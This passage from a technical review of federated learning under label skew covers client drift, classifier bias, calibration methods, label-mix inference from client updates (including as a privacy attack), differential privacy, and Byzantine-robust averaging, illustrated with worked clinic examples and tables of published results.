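With one local step, the sum over j is empty, so label skew adds no gap. The paper's appendix prints the sum from j = 0, which would leave a label term even with one local step, but the derivation there gives a starting index of 1.

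The inequality applies to pure label skew, because it uses the same gradient for a given class on every client. It is too loose to predict the size of the gap. If aₖ is 1.01 and clients take 100 steps per round, it allows the old gap to grow 2.7-fold in one round and about 21,000-fold in ten. It also can't explain why accuracy collapses so suddenly near the maximum distance, since the new gap grows roughly in proportion to dₖ. When Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after one round, it did increase with the distance in every layer, most clearly in the first and last.

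Nair, Jagadeesh and Datta (2026), in *Fast Convergence through Distributed Augmentation for Class-Imbalanced Federated Learning*, separated label skew from other differences between clients. Their limit on the average squared gradient over R rounds contains the term

(H − 1)² · L² · (C · G² · I + Γ + σ²) / R

Here C is the number of classes, L bounds how fast gradients change, G bounds their size, and σ² is the noise from training on small batches. I measures label skew as the average squared distance between each client's label proportions and the overall proportions. Γ measures differences between clients' gradients for the same class, such as those caused by a new camera. A client can reduce I by creating extra examples of its rare classes, but this does not directly reduce Γ.

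This term also disappears when clients take only one local step per round. It shrinks with more rounds if the step size is reduced accordingly, which fits the suspicion that some of the collapses reported in 2026 came partly from training for only 15 or 20 rounds.

### Client drift

*SCAFFOLD* attributes the harm to averaging, because the average of the weights that minimise each client's own error usually differs from the weights that minimise the clients' overall error.

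In the earlier example, 10% of clinic A's 300 patients and 60% of clinic B's 100 patients have flu. Suppose the model ignores symptoms and gives every patient the same chance of flu, so its only weight is a bias. The best bias for each clinic is the logarithm of the odds of flu, which is −2.20 at A and 0.41 at B. FedAvg's weighted average is 0.75 × (−2.20) + 0.25 × 0.41 = −1.55, which corresponds to a 17.6% chance of flu. The correct figure for the pooled patients is 22.5%.

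How far the average goes wrong depends on the amount of local training. If the server starts from the correct 22.5% and the clinics use a step size of 1, one round has this effect:

| Local steps at each clinic | Averaged model's chance of flu |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 21.9% |
| 10 | 20.5% |
| Until each clinic reaches its own optimum | 17.6% |

In the last case, more rounds would not help because each would end at 17.6% again. At the correct starting point, B's gradient is three times as large as A's, which exactly balances A's threefold weight in the average. But B's optimum is only 1.7 times as far away as A's, because the error curve bends more sharply on the way to B's optimum than on the way to A's, so the average moves toward A's optimum. If both curves bent equally, the average of the local optima would be correct.

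*SCAFFOLD* proves that the problem is real for FedAvg and not just a weakness of earlier analyses. In some cases, the error after R rounds is at least proportional to G²/R², where G now measures how much the clients' gradients differ. This holds with as few as two local steps, even if all clients take part and use their full data at every step. Smaller steps reduce the drift but slow training.

The proposed remedy is a correction to each local step. Client k stores an estimate cₖ of its own usual gradient, the server keeps the average c of these estimates, and the client takes the step

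w ← w − η (gₖ(w) − cₖ + c)

where gₖ(w) is its current gradient. The correction removes what is peculiar to the client and adds what is common to all. Clients have to remember cₖ between rounds and send twice as many numbers.

The accompanying experiments used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, split among 100 clients of which 20 took part in each round. The table gives the number of rounds that a simple linear classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy:

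| Training per round | Sorted by label | 10% shuffled | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on all local data | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg, 1 pass (5 steps) | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg, 5 passes | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedAvg, 20 passes | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| SCAFFOLD, 5 passes | 152 | 20 | 10 |
| SCAFFOLD, 20 passes | 266 | 11 | 4 |

On sorted data, extra local training made FedAvg slower, as the theory predicts, but shuffling a tenth of the data reversed this. With a small neural network, FedAvg beat single steps even on fully sorted data, reaching 78.7% accuracy after 1,000 rounds against 76.6%, and SCAFFOLD reached 80.1%. Client drift is easy to demonstrate in simple models, but in neural networks the benefit of more local training can outweigh the harm from drift.

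### When only some clients take part

If the server picks S of N clients in each round, the analysis in *SCAFFOLD* adds a term to the number of rounds FedAvg needs:

(1 − S/N) · G² / (μ · S · ε)

Here ε is the target error and μ is the least curvature of the error function. The term is zero when every client takes part. It does not contain the number of local steps, so taking fewer steps can't remove it. This problem is separate from drift, because it can arise when the chosen clients together have the wrong mix of labels.

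For example, if 100 clients hold one class each, with ten clients per class, and the server picks ten clients at random, each class has a 33% chance of being absent from the round. On average, more than three of the ten classes are missing. Every client in that round then lowers the scores of those classes, and no client raises them. In the EMNIST experiments with sorted data, FedAvg with five passes needed 179 rounds to reach 45% accuracy when 20% of clients took part, 334 when 5% did, and more than 1,000 when 1% did. With a tenth of the data shuffled, it needed only 12, 17 and 35 rounds.

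A server can reduce this problem by choosing clients whose labels complement one another. *Optimizing Federated Learning by Entropy-Based Client Selection* (2024) proposes picking a group whose combined labels resemble the global mix, which it assumes to be even. *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (2025) also covers federations in which some classes are rarer overall. In those federations, matching the actual label mix helped most when the imbalance was strong, and FedAvg gained more than the other strategies tested. To choose clients this way, the server needs some knowledge of each client's labels, which FedAvg does not provide.

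### Where in the network the damage lies

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, compared the layers of ten clients' models. They split CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet partition (α = 0.1) and trained a seven-layer network for 100 rounds, with ten local passes per round. They gave all the local models the same test images and measured how similar each layer's outputs were across clients. The outputs were less similar in deeper layers and least similar in the last layer, the classifier. The classifier's weights were also larger for classes with more training examples.

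To find out how much this matters, they froze the rest of the trained network and retrained only the classifier on the pooled training data:

| Dirichlet α | FedAvg | Classifier retrained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.62% | 72.51% | 3.89 |
| 0.1 | 58.55% | 64.70% | 6.15 |
| 0.05 | 52.33% | 57.53% | 5.20 |

A fiftieth of the data was enough for a clear improvement. Constraining the classifier during training helped much less. A penalty for moving away from the server's classifier added at most half a point, and forcing equal weight sizes was slightly harmful at α = 0.05.

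A real federation can't pool its data like this, so the experiment is only a diagnosis. For practical use, Luo and colleagues had clients send the mean and spread of each class's features, which are the outputs of the layer below the classifier. The server then generated artificial features with the same statistics and retrained the classifier on them.

They concluded that the classifier is the primary reason for the loss of accuracy, but their own figures make this doubtful. As α fell from 0.5 to 0.05, FedAvg lost 16.3 points, and with retrained classifiers it still lost 15.0. A biased classifier therefore explains very little of the difference between mild and severe skew. The rest presumably comes from the features, which a new classifier cannot repair. The classifiers also differ most between clients, which is unsurprising because they predict the labels, and the clients' labels differ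 by design.

Intervening during training had more effect than repairing the model afterwards. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data*, also found that clients' updates agreed in the early layers of a larger network and diverged in the last ones. They applied SCAFFOLD's correction to the last layers only and needed fewer rounds than earlier methods to reach the same accuracy, while sending only slightly more data than FedAvg. The early layers then differed more between clients than before, so such differences do not necessarily harm the model. Correction during training may have worked better because the classifier's errors determine how the layers below it learn, so a classifier that is biased throughout training also makes the features worse.

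### Correcting the scores for the local label mix

*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* describes the same bias class by class. Five clients trained on skewed CIFAR-10 data for 400 rounds, and the researchers tested the shared global model just before a local update and each client's model just after it. Each local model was better than the global one at the client's most common classes, much worse at its rare ones, and almost never right about classes missing from its data.

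The paper gives a condition under which a client's training lowers the score for a rare class even though the client has examples of it. At the clinic, each flu patient raises the flu score, and each cold patient lowers it by an amount that depends on how much the cold looks like flu. If there are enough colds for each case of flu, the flu score falls even for flu patients. The clinic has no measles patients to raise the measles score, so the condition holds for measles with any number of colds.

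The proposed correction lowers the score of every class during local training, and lowers rare classes the most. It subtracts τ / n_c^(1/4) from each score, where n_c is the client's number of examples of the class and τ is a setting. A class with 10,000 examples loses 0.1τ and one with 16 examples loses 0.5τ. To get the rare class right despite the larger subtraction, the model has to learn a higher score for it. The subtraction does not apply when the model is in use.

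The reasoning is that P(y | x) depends on the local label mix but P(x | y) does not, so clients that target P(x | y) diverge less. A simpler version multiplies exp(z_c) by the class's local share before normalising. At the clinic with the new model, the corrected probabilities are then 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which equal the clinic's label shares. All three bias gradients are therefore zero, and the label mix alone no longer moves the biases.

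The correction assumes that all classes matter equally when the model is used. This suits a balanced test set, but a model trained this way could diagnose a disease too often in a population where it is rare.

### The case that theory exaggerates the harm

Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* that analyses based on differences between clients make FedAvg look much worse than it is. In theory, SCAFFOLD needs far fewer rounds than FedAvg, but they point out that the two methods perform about equally well on many realistic datasets.

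They attribute the discrepancy to a shortcut in earlier proofs, which add up how far each client's update strays, regardless of direction. The server uses only the average update, in which opposite errors can cancel. For example, in ten local steps from the pooled optimum, the bias falls by 0.67 at clinic A (10% flu) and rises by 1.54 at clinic B (60% flu), but the weighted average falls by only 0.12.

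Their alternative measure is the average drift at the optimum:

ρ = ‖ w* − Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ ‖ / (η · H)

Each client k starts from the best global weights w* and takes H steps on its full data, which gives the local weights wₖ. The measure ρ is the distance between w* and the average of the local weights, divided by the step size and by H. If ρ is zero, the local weights average to w*, however far the individual clients move.

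Wang and colleagues estimated ρ on two datasets with natural clients, FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer) and a Stack Overflow next-word prediction dataset (posts grouped by user). On both, ρ² stayed close to zero as the number of local steps increased, while the average squared deviation of individual clients grew. During a FedAvg run on FEMNIST, the individual deviations were about ten times the averaged one at rounds 50 and 100. They also proved that when ρ is zero, heterogeneity does not slow FedAvg down.

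The proof requires a strongly convex error function, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, and neural networks don't have one. The motivating example also differs from label skew. Its clients all share the same P(y | x), and their local optima differ only because of noise from small samples, which cancels as the number of clients grows. Chen and colleagues proved that under label skew with a common P(x | y), P(y | x) must differ between clients whenever the classes overlap. Adding more clients like clinics A and B would not change ρ.

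Cancellation is even harder when a client is missing a class. Suppose clinic A has no flu patients and 90% of clinic B's patients have flu, so the pooled share is still 22.5%. Ten local steps from the optimum now lower the averaged model's predicted flu share to 18.0% instead of 20.5%. A's best bias is minus infinity, so with unlimited local training the averaged model's prediction approaches zero.

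Wang and colleagues accept that training is slower when heterogeneity is larger on what they call pathological datasets, which include the kind of artificial splits most label-skew studies use. When ρ is very large, they suggest giving clients personalised models instead of trying to train a single model better. Their objection is convincing for federations in which clients share most of their labels, and the loss of only about three points on Flickr-Mammal is consistent with it, but it doesn't account for the collapse when each client has only one class.

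### Uneven labels and absent labels

Most measures of skew treat an absent class as an extremely rare one. The 2018 results already suggested that this is a mistake. The model was slightly worse when each client had two classes than when each had 91% of its data in one class and the rest in others, even though the two-class clients are much less skewed by the squared distance that Nair and colleagues use (0.40 against 0.73).

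Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, argue that logits calibration fails when a class's local share is zero, because the correction multiplies the class's softmax term by zero and so removes it from the training error. Local training then stops pushing the class's score down, but does nothing to preserve it as the rest of the network changes. In their tests, accuracy on missing classes still fell sharply during local training with calibration, in one case almost to zero.

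Their method, FedVLS, keeps the correction and adds two terms. One makes the local model preserve the global model's relative probabilities among the missing classes. The other penalises high scores for common classes on examples that belong to other classes. With ten clients and a network called MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 accuracy was:

| Split | FedAvg | Logits calibration | FedVLS |
|---|---|---|---|
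| Dirichlet, parameter 0.5 | 91.5% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Dirichlet, parameter 0.1 | 82.0% | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Dirichlet, parameter 0.05 | 62.9% | 57.3% | 75.7% |
| Two shards per client | 44.6% | 55.1% | 68.0% |

Guo and colleagues attribute calibration's poor result at 0.05 to the many missing classes. This is probably not the full explanation, because the clients with two shards in the last row lack at least eight classes, yet calibration gained more than ten points over FedAvg there. Dirichlet partitions, unlike shards, often leave a client with only a handful of examples of some class, and the large handicap for such classes may have contributed to the poor result.

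At a parameter of 0.05, calibration alone reached 57.3% accuracy. Adding only the term for missing classes raised this to 71.5%, and adding only the penalty on common classes raised it to 70.3%, so restraining common classes helps almost as much as protecting missing ones. The term for missing classes preserves their probabilities only relative to each other, so it would do nothing at the clinic, where measles is the only missing disease.

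None of these corrections help with a class that no client has. *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets* (2025) describes a case where the server trains the global model to match the clients' predictions. All clients give the unseen label a probability near zero, so this training penalises the global model for giving it a higher one. This can also make the model worse at labels that clients do have.

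In *Disentangling Federated Learning Heterogeneity*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) present the Skew-Scarcity Disentanglement Indicator, which separately measures uneven quantities among the labels that clients have and deviations due to the labels they lack. They also derive a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than in training. As the number of clients grows, missing labels become the largest risk in this bound, and accuracy on rare labels suffers most.

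In experiments on image datasets, adding clients while the number of labels stayed the same made accuracy more uneven across labels. The researchers attribute this mainly to worse coverage. The effect was stronger when more labels were missing across the federation as a whole, and performance could then break down with fewer clients.

The connection is plausible when a fixed dataset is split among more clients, because each is then more likely to lack a class. A class that makes up 1% of the data will be missing from 0.7% of clients with 500 random examples each, but from 61% of clients with 50. However, smaller clients also have less data for every other class, and Umashankar and colleagues found that this can do harm even as label mixes become more alike. A bound also shows only which risk could dominate, not how much accuracy a particular federation will lose to it. To use the indicator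 for diagnosis, an operator would need to know the proportion of each label on each client.

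## Reading a client's label mix from its updates: attempts since 2019

The server never receives a client's labels, but they affect how the model's output biases change during local training. A server that also has the model's predictions can estimate the label mix from this change. It could use the estimate to choose clients whose labels complement one another, for example. *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that many methods for handling imbalance begin by estimating class proportions, and that disclosing even these could expose confidential information.

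### Solving the gradient formula for the labels

If a client takes one local step of size η on its full data, the gradient formula from the previous section gives

share of c in the client's data = mean predicted probability of c + (change in b_c) / η

In the earlier clinic example, 80% of patients have a cold, 20% have flu and none have measles. A new model gives each disease a probability of one third, and one step of size 1 changes the three biases by +0.467, −0.133 and −0.333. The server recovers the exact mix by adding each change to the initial probability of 0.333, which gives 0.8 for colds, 0.2 for flu and 0 for measles.

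### What blurs the estimate

Clients usually take many steps. Suppose the server divides the total change by the number of steps, as if the model's predictions had stayed at one third throughout. In fact they move towards the clinic's own mix, so each later step changes the biases less. If only the biases change, the server's estimates come out as follows:

| Local steps | Cold | Flu | Measles |
|---|---|---|---|
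| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 22.9% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 56.9% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 47.3% | 32.3% | 20.3% |

After ten steps, the server would estimate that a fifth of the patients have a disease the clinic has never seen. In this simple case, it could correct the error by replaying the training with different label mixes until one produced the observed change. In a real network, the other weights also change in ways that depend on the patients' symptoms, so the server needs example patient records to replay the training. Most of the methods below therefore require auxiliary data, a small labelled set that the server gets from elsewhere.

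A model that already predicts well causes a different problem. Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, derive the expected change in the bias of class c as

η · R · (D_c · Σⱼ Eⱼ − E_c)

Here D_c is class c's share of the client's data, and R is the number of local passes, each treated as one step on the full data. E_c is the average probability the model gives to class c on examples of other classes. In a new model with three classes, every E is one third and the formula matches the one above.

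Suppose training has reduced every E to 0.01. One step at the same clinic changes the biases by only +0.014, −0.004 and −0.010, about 3% of the earlier amounts, and small mistakes about the model's errors matter much more. If the server uses 0.015 as E for measles, it will estimate that 14% of the patients have measles. Before this training, the same mistake would have produced an estimate of 0.5%. The formula is also valid only if the model wrongly gives flu the same probability whatever disease the patient really has. This condition fails if the model confuses flu with colds but not with measles.

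With adaptive optimizers such as Adam, the update is no longer proportional to the gradient, as Chen and Vikalo point out. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so the first step moves every weight by about η, whatever the size of its gradient. The clinic's biases would change by +η, −η and −η. The server could tell that colds are more common than the model predicted, but it could not distinguish a flu share of 20% from a measles share of zero.

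### The label mix of a whole round

The earliest of these methods, in *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), is designed for a participant who sees the global model but not other clients' individual updates. It compares the model's change over a round with the changes that examples of a single label produce. This requires about as many examples of each label as a typical client has, and rough estimates of how many clients take part and how many labels each one holds.

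In tests with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, they judged correctly whether a label was present in 92% to 99% of cases. They also estimated how many of the ten clients held it, and came within one of the true number in 91% to 100% of cases. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because on the datasets with ten labels, always answering "four" would come within one of the true number in about two thirds of rounds. Each client in those datasets had three to five main labels, so on average four of the ten clients held any given label. Success fell to 87% in the worst case when clients made more local passes, and to 82% with very small batches.

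A year later Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning*, turned the idea into a monitor that warns the operator of imbalance. For a weight that feeds the output of class c, and leaving out scaling constants, the monitor assumes that

observed change = N_c · u + (N − N_c) · v

The monitor estimates N_c, the number of the round's N examples that belong to class c, from the change in a weight. One example of class c changes the weight by u, and one example of another class changes it by v on average. The monitor measures u and v on balanced auxiliary data, with 32 examples of each class, and solves for N_c. It repeats this for every weight that reacts clearly more to class c than to the others, and averages the answers. Clients only have to report how many examples they hold in total.

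With 20 of 100 clients in each round, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true mix averaged above 0.98 across four datasets, where 1 means identical proportions. This measure is lenient: if ten classes are equally common, an estimate that gives five of them 8% each and the other five 12% each still scores 0.98. The label mix in each round was also fairly even, because each client held a random selection of classes in equal amounts. With ten classes, always guessing an even mix would score about 0.987 on average in such rounds. The scores rose when more clients took part, but so would the score for always guessing an even mix. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor estimates an unusual mix.

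If a similar imbalance persists over several rounds, the system switches the clients to a training loss that gives rare classes more weight. When common classes had 100 times as many examples as rare ones, this raised accuracy on the rare classes from 46.8% to 56.5% on MNIST, but only from 1.0% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10. Detecting the imbalance early made a larger difference. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that the operator could replace the data with a balanced set as soon as the imbalance was detected. Final accuracy on CIFAR-10's rare classes was 68.3% when the data was replaced a fifth of the way through training, and 3.3% when it was replaced nine tenths of the way through.

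The auxiliary data have to resemble the clients' data. Wang and colleagues say that the same set can be reused for a long time unless the training data change significantly. This condition is awkward for detecting change, because a new camera could alter how the weights respond to each class, and the monitor might then report a new label mix when only the look of the pictures has changed.

### Choosing clients by their output biases

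Chen and Vikalo's method needs no auxiliary data, but the server must see each client's update separately. The server converts each client's bias changes into proportions with a softmax and calculates their entropy, which is high for an even mix and low when one class dominates, rather than estimating label shares. It then groups clients whose entropy and direction of change are similar. Early in training it favours the groups with balanced data, and it gradually shifts to sampling all groups equally.

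This reduced the number of rounds needed to reach a set accuracy:

| Data | Random selection | Selection by output bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | 149 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 898 | 123 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 191 | 86 |
| Chinese news | 83 | 27 |

In these runs, most clients had severely skewed data and a minority had much more balanced data. The method works well only with such a minority. On the news data, when even the most balanced clients had fairly skewed data, it reached 79.7% accuracy, against 79.4% for an older method that groups clients by the similarity of their whole updates. Clients used Adam in all the experiments except the one on clothing, so a rough ranking of clients can be useful even when their exact label shares can't be estimated.

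Entropy alone would miss some shifts. If the clinic went from 80% colds and 20% flu to 20% colds and 80% flu, its label entropy would stay the same, but its bias changes would point in a different direction.

Chen and Vikalo argue that their method protects privacy because the server does not know the model's error rates E and so cannot solve for the label shares. This protection is weak because a server with a few labelled examples can estimate those rates. In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), Chen and Vikalo recovered labels from updates that clients had computed over several local passes, using a server that had auxiliary data and knew the clients' step size.

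### The same estimate as a privacy leak

A hospital may not want to disclose what share of its patients have cancer, and a shop may not want to reveal what it sells most. Security researchers therefore treat estimating a client's label mix as an attack by an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but analyses the updates it receives.

*Decaf* (Dai, Zhou and Fu, 2024) identified every missing class correctly on five image datasets. Training without a class only ever lowers that class's scores, so its absence is visible in the update. The estimates for the remaining classes were less accurate. For one client whose CIFAR-10 data was split 40%, 10% and 50% among three classes, the estimate was 37%, 25% and 38%. Dai and colleagues state that the largest error is consistently below five percentage points when no class is missing, but their results include a client with all ten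 classes whose most common class was estimated at 16% when its true share was 24%. The method blends in a reference update from balanced data to keep the estimate steady, and the clients used an adaptive optimizer. Both could have pulled the estimates towards an even mix.

More recent studies train a separate model to infer the label mix. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Data*, simulated clients with known label mixes and recorded how their accuracy on each class changed from round to round. Nakarmi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-Listing*, used a similar method with last-layer updates in graph networks, which learn from items and the links between them, such as papers and their citations. Both groups measure error as the distance between the true and estimated mixes, using the same distance that Zhao and colleagues used for skew. Half of this distance is the share of records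 assigned to the wrong class.

| Study | Clients | Error | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Dirichlet partitions of images and news texts | 0.06 to 0.11 | Decaf: 0.08 to 0.41 |
| Nakarmi and colleagues | Random label mixes | 0.09 to 0.23 | Random guess: 0.34 to 1.05 |
| Nakarmi and colleagues | One class each | 0.86 to 1.68 | Random guess: 0.94 to 1.79 |

Ma and colleagues' method assigned about 3% to 5% of records to the wrong class. They tested it on 300 simulated clients of the same kind as the 900 it was trained on, so it might do worse on a real client with different data. The method also needs a client's updates from many rounds, and if the client's label mix changed partway through, those updates would reflect both the old and new proportions.

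The graph attack did worst on clients with a single class, the kind of skew that harms the global model most. For these clients, it was less accurate than guessing on two of the four datasets, although Nakarmi and colleagues conclude that it beats the alternatives particularly in such cases. The server also had generous auxiliary data, a fifth of each original dataset. With artificial data instead, errors on random mixes rose to between 0.29 and 0.71. For comparison, they also ran an active attack, in which the server tampers with the model it sends out. This attack kept the error below 0.1 everywhere, but it is easier to detect and makes the trained model less accurate.

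### What privacy protection does to shift detection

To identify which client has changed, an operator needs information that privacy protection is meant to hide. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, which rules out every per-client method described here. The server can still estimate the combined label mix of all clients in a round, but one client barely affects it. If flu rises from 10% to 60% of labels at one of 100 equally large clinics, its overall share rises by half a percentage point. A simultaneous fall of the same size at another clinic would leave the overall share unchanged.

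*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists an attack that bypasses secure aggregation and recovers clients' private labels. Secure aggregation may therefore fail to stop a dishonest operator, even though it keeps an honest one from checking individual clients.

Differential privacy works by adding random noise, so that no single record has much influence on what the client sends. A number called the privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller budget means more noise. Ma and colleagues tested their attack with noise on the clients' side:

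| Privacy budget ε | Error of the estimated label mix | Accuracy of the client's model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.13 | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 87.8% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 85.7% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 77.3% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 50.5% |

Noise that left the model usable barely hid the label mix. The results also suggest that an operator could allow moderate noise and still notice large shifts, at least for clients like these, with 3,000 to 5,000 records each.

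Small clients are harder to read. Suppose two clinics each send the server their label counts, with noise on every count. Adding or removing one patient changes one count by 1, so a standard method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With a strict budget of ε = 0.1, the noise on each count averages ten patients in one direction or the other. Both clinics have 80% colds, 20% flu and no measles, and both happen to draw −6, +14 and +9:

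| | Cold | Flu | Measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 records: true counts | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| With noise | 34 | 24 | 9 |
| Estimated shares | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| 5,000 records: true counts | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| With noise | 3,994 | 1,014 | 9 |
| Estimated shares | 79.6% | 20.2% | 0.2% |

The small clinic appears to have nearly twice as much flu as it really does, and a disease that none of its patients have. Its estimated label mix is a distance of 0.59 from the true one, compared with less than 0.01 for the large clinic. Even without privacy noise, the number of flu patients varies by chance, typically by about 3 among 50 patients and 28 among 5,000. The noise has a standard deviation of 14, which far exceeds this variation at the small clinic but adds little to it at the large one. Such noise therefore does much more harm in a federation of phones or small practices than in a federation of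 hospitals.

Some federations extend the differential privacy guarantee from single records to whole clients. The noise then has to mask everything a client contributes, including a sudden change in its labels.

### A new mix or an old one?

Even if the server knew that exactly 60% of a clinic's patients have flu, comparing the clinic with others would show only that its mix is unusual. To tell whether the mix has changed, the server needs earlier estimates for the same clinic. If it picks 20 of 100 clients at random in each round, a clinic takes part every fifth round on average. In a large federation of phones, a client may never return.

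A client's estimates from different rounds may not be comparable. As the model improves, the signal in the biases shrinks and the error of the estimate changes. If the server estimates 45% flu in round 10 and 60% in round 50, the clinic's share of flu patients may have risen, or only the estimation error may have changed.

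## Telling unusual honest clients from attackers: robust averaging since 2020

An unusual label mix can also come from false labels. Take the clinic where 80% of patients have a cold and 20% have flu, and suppose someone swaps the two labels in its records. The clinic now trains on 20% colds and 80% flu, the same proportions an honest clinic might have during an outbreak. One local step from the same new model as before changes the output biases of both clinics identically:

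| | Cold | Flu | Measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clinic with 80% flu | −0.133 | +0.467 | −0.333 |
| Clinic with 80% colds and swapped labels | −0.133 | +0.467 | −0.333 |

The rest of the update does differ, because the tampered clinic's update raises the flu score for people with cold symptoms. Detecting this requires knowing which symptoms belong to which disease. If few other clients have flu cases in their data, the server has little to compare the update with.

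Leaving out the tampered clinic protects the global model, but leaving out the honest one may prevent the model from learning to recognize a disease that appears only in that clinic's data.

Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send the server anything, whether because of malice or a fault. Robust averaging rules replace FedAvg's weighted average with a result that a minority of Byzantine clients can't move very far.

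### Rules that discard outliers

Three of these rules are in wide use:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- Krum picks the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours and ignores all the others.

These three robust averaging rules work well when honest clients have similar data, because honest updates then lie close together. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that the rules can fail under skew even if nobody attacks. In their simplest example, about half of the clients report −1 and the rest report +1. The true average is close to 0, but all three rules return −1 or +1.

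They found the same problem on MNIST with only honest clients. In the skewed version, each digit had about half as many examples as the one before, and each client received a slice of the label-sorted data.

| Rule | Even split | Sorted by label | Sorted by label, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
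| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The losses look moderate only because the test images had the same imbalance as the training images. The three most common digits made up about 87% of the test images, so a model could get the other seven digits wrong and still score about 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits.

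Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each update can pull the result away from that guess. It lost nothing here, but someone has to set the limit, and the right setting depends on how much honest clients differ. If no update's pull exceeds the limit, the result is the plain average.

Bucketing, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the group averages. If the groups are pairs, and half of the clients report −1 and half report +1, about half of the pairs average to 0, so the median is usually 0 too. But one malicious client can corrupt a whole group, so pairing can double the share of bad inputs.

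*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky shuffle can leave the groups as different as the clients were, so bucketing is not guaranteed to help in any particular round. The paper compares bucketing with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the updates most similar to it. In its experiments, mixing consistently gave better estimates of the honest clients' average update.

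### Eight clients against two

Suppose eight clients report a gradient of 0 and two report 5. The right average is 1 if all ten are honest and 0 if the two are malicious. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer.

| Server's answer | Error if the two are honest | Error if the two are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (Krum and both medians) | 1 | 0 |
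| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any answer below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.5 if the two clients are honest, and any answer above 0.5 is too high by more than 0.5 if they are malicious, so no rule can guarantee an error below 0.5.

Bucketing in pairs doesn't help, because at most two of the five pairs can contain a 5, so the median stays at 0. Nearest-neighbour mixing in groups of eight turns each 5 into 1.25 but leaves the zeros unchanged, so the median is still 0. Centred clipping reaches 0.5 if it starts from 0 and limits each client's pull to 2.5, but the server's operator would have to know in advance that this limit suits the case.

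Waiting doesn't help either. If the two clients keep reporting in the same way, the server faces the same choice in every round.

### The general limit

Karimireddy and colleagues extended this argument to training as a whole. For any algorithm, they proved, there are sets of clients for which the final weights w satisfy

E ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ δ · ζ² / 4

- f is the average error of the honest clients. Its gradient ∇f is zero at the best weights, so the left side measures how far training stops short of them. The E averages over any random choices the algorithm makes.
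- δ is the share of clients that may be malicious.
- ζ² is a limit on heterogeneity. At any weights, the squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average must not exceed ζ² on average.

The eight-and-two case is an instance of their proof, with δ = 0.2. If all ten clients are honest, eight are 1 away from the average and two are 4 away, so the mean squared distance is (8 × 1 + 2 × 16) / 10 = 4. The proof uses a looser value, ζ² = 5. The bound is then 0.2 × 5 / 4 = 0.25, which is the square of 0.5.

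The limit disappears if every client is certain to be honest or if all honest clients have the same gradients. Otherwise, more training cannot remove it. Because it describes the worst case, no method can guarantee a smaller error, but a particular skewed federation may lose less. Training with bucketing achieves an error of the same order, so only the constant in the bound could still improve.

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way around it. If the differences between honest clients' updates shrink to zero as training succeeds, a client whose updates still point in another direction near the end stands out. The differences shrink this way when the model is large enough to fit every honest client's training data, which they consider typical of modern networks.

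Label skew with overlapping classes makes this assumption doubtful. In the model that ignores symptoms, clinics A and B have gradients of 0.125 and −0.375 at the best shared prediction, and more training does not change them. A large network could reduce both gradients to zero by memorising individual patients, but that would not help it diagnose new ones.

### Tighter limits since 2023

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used a more realistic measure of heterogeneity. They let the mean squared distance between honest gradients and their average be as large as G² + B² ‖∇f(w)‖². G² is the disagreement that remains at the best weights, and B² sets how much more the clients may disagree further away. If m of n clients are malicious, the limit becomes

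‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ ¼ · m / (n − (2 + B²) · m) · G²

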